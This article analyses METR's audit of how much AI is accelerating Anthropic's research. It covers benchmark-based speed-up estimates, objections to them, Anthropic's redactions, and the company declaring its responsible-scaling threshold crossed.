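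The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's best estimate, and a company can't be expected to publish every doubt. But readers would have understood it the same way if the estimate had been 1.2. Anthropic again made a rule-out claim without stating the margin, which this time was almost zero. METR concluded in its review that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

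Anthropic gave numbers for the speed-up in its next system cards. The blogger Zvi reports a figure of at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. These figures are a clear improvement on "less than a factor of 2" because readers can compare them with the threshold and with later estimates.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

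From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and they published their findings on November 5. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power use, headcounts, surveys, figures on code output and spending on agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. It withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so its study was an audit of Anthropic's records and included no new tests of what the models could do.

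METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. Research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and AI progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, so other inputs would have to grow very fast to double the pace. According to the German translation of the findings in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the team still disagreed at the end. Most of those who worked on the project had come to believe that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The claim covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

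The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark results. METR found that since October 2025 it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as finding that benchmark progress over the past year equalled that of the previous two years.

METR could use three unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October. It recorded the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees to put released and unreleased models on one timeline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR arrived at a higher figure than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because of the new models.

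The extra models helped address the main weakness of Anthropic's spring estimates, which had depended on Mythos Preview alone. After a one-time jump, later models should follow a line above the old trend and parallel to it, whereas a lasting speed-up should take them further and further above it. The unreleased models made a lasting speed-up look more plausible.

### How firm the factor of 1.9 is

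The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models. Under other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The assumption matters because AECI has no natural unit. Benchmark results can show that one model is better than another, but the gap in points depends partly on the statistical model. If analysts assume that the hardest tasks vary widely in difficulty, the newest models gain more points for solving them, and the recent part of the line becomes steeper. At a factor of 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration. In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Rodriguez says that METR also tried other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models, and that nearly every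 version still gave a factor of around two. The extremes are therefore less typical than the range suggests, but they can't be ruled out from the published scores alone.

Rodriguez considers an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord the strongest she has seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Ord argues that, allowing for this gain, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as the old trend. Anthropic's old trend was about 13.6 AECI points a year, so the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 times that rate is about 7 points over the year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line in the spring. Ord's reading is right only if most of that gap came from the size of the training run, which is possible.

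It can be reconciled with METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration if compute grew steadily overall but Anthropic used an unusually large share of it in one run. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but simply the part that Anthropic didn't redact. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is fair for anyone who trusts METR, but outsiders can't settle the disagreement because they can't see that evidence.

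Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. If it was catching up, some of the gain could come from adopting methods that others had found, and that part would end once it caught up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but said he came away convinced.

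| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Less than 2 |
| August risk report, private version | Just below 2, "plausible" that it is more |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 card | About 1.7 |
| METR, growth of AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

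These figures do not all use the same baseline. In August Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast it would go without AI, whereas METR's growth rates measure Anthropic's progress against its own past. A company could double its pace without any help from AI by hiring many more researchers.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR estimates that about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026 came from using AI, and calls this estimate subjective and very uncertain. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled is therefore compatible with a claim that AI has not doubled it. The 1.7 figure probably slightly understates AI's total contribution, since Anthropic was already using AI to some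 extent during the earlier period.

The case that AI accounts for a large share of the acceleration rests partly on ruling out other explanations. METR is confident that training compute was not growing faster than before. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough probably played a large role in late 2025, but Rodriguez says they can't explain why the acceleration has lasted. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. The argument is weaker if the list of alternatives is incomplete, and much of what METR used to compare them is redacted.

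The timing also fits, because the slope changed around October 2025, when Claude had become good enough to write code for hours by itself. Interviews suggest this could speed up research by letting people try far more experiments, including some they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to implement. One researcher had seen promising directions emerge because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". People still judge which results are promising in this kind of work, so agents could speed it up even if they judge results as poorly as the agents in the NeurIPS study did.

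METR's interviewees said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and was making few fully autonomous contributions. Some described early signs of more independent AI work in several parts of model training, and METR expects such work to play a larger role soon.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, suggests a more dramatic change. It estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research as of August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, so the index does not contradict what METR heard, but the word "leads" may suggest that Claude worked more independently. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share could also rise because inexpensive agents take on many extra tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, even if they take over no work from researchers.

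Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation uses six months of data to project a longer period. If the tasks left to people are those that need the most judgement, automation could slow well before it reaches 100 percent.

### Reasons the estimate could be too low or too high

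METR gives three reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, which an average over the past year would miss. Automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. AECI has also at times grown more slowly than the models' real effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores have not risen much faster even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

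On the other hand, METR's estimate may be too high for three reasons. METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. AECI also consists mostly of tasks whose results are easy to check, and models could be improving at those much faster than at open-ended work. Finally, Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 25 percent higher than METR measured for that period, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

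The focus on checkable tasks matters most for the link between speed and danger, because getting answers faster would help less and less if research came to depend on choosing good questions.

METR looked for such limits and found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Its view changed several times during the 11-week search as new information came in, and it says it is not confident in its current view. The search therefore gives little reason to expect no obstacle, but it does weaken any safety case that assumes one will appear in time.

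Some specialists still changed their minds. Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said he had been seriously wrong. These revisions show that not all specialists had expected the result, but they add little independent support for it because the specialists were reacting to the same partly redacted document.

### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, along with METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. METR kept control of its overall conclusions and could disclose where they depended on redacted material. METR also included a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss. In May, by contrast, Anthropic had redacted nothing from METR's review of the February risk report.

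Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on the day of publication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that revealing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR had described.

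The argument is reasonable for training methods and for anything that would tell a competitor where to invest. It is harder to apply to more detailed estimates of the acceleration itself, which METR says it also couldn't give because of the redactions. A narrower range would show the public how close the company was to its threshold without telling a competitor much. Anthropic may have had specific reasons in each case, but nobody outside can tell, because some redactions, according to METR, are hard even to describe without revealing what they hide.

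METR writes that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". They have some reason to trust it, since METR takes no payment for such work, had not expected the result and published its internal disagreements. But the two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. METR considered them the company's best-informed people on the subject, but if they misread their own data, METR could easily have made the same mistake. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence, much of which could plausibly be read in several ways.

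One remedy would be to let other people see the full version under similar rules. Zvi suggests Congress demand it. If a second team reached the same figure from the same documents, that would make the conclusion more credible without giving anything to Anthropic's competitors.

### Anthropic decides that it has crossed the threshold

In its separate review of the August risk report, METR agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its acceleration threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that the company appeared to have crossed it, based on her reading of her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy.

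METR's findings bear on all three parts of the policy's test: the doubled pace, the role of automation and the prospect of even greater acceleration. The doubling was the least certain, because a true factor of 1.3 would fall short of it unless Anthropic also expected its next models to speed things up. METR also used a different baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy Anthropic adopted in February used the pace of 2018 to 2024.

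Anthropic announced its decision in the documents for its stock-market listing. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, Anthropic warned investors in the November 2 version that it might be approaching the threshold, and treated the threshold as reached in the November 10 version. Rodriguez says Anthropic based this on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models. The day before, it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes as two variants of one model, promoted for their speed and lower cost.

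Anthropic had planned that by the time it reached this point, its models would be much harder to steal and it would be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In the filing, it said only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised an analysis "in the coming weeks" of the pace of progress and where the company stands against its policy, along with new security and safety measures.

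A threshold based on the pace of progress can take effect long after the pace changes. METR dates the change to October 2025, and Anthropic declared the threshold crossed 13 months later. For most of that time, it was unclear from the evidence whether a new trend had begun or one model was unusually good, and relying on a shorter record would have made a false alarm more likely. A developer that waits for statistically convincing evidence of a doubling will work at the faster pace for months before its safeguards are due, unless it acts on its forecasts, as the policy allows.

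Anthropic's decision does not mean that Claude can improve itself without people. In July, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5 card that the model was not close to substituting for its researchers and had not dramatically accelerated research. The claim about acceleration was out of date within four months, but METR's finding that AI mostly assists people is consistent with the claim about substitution.
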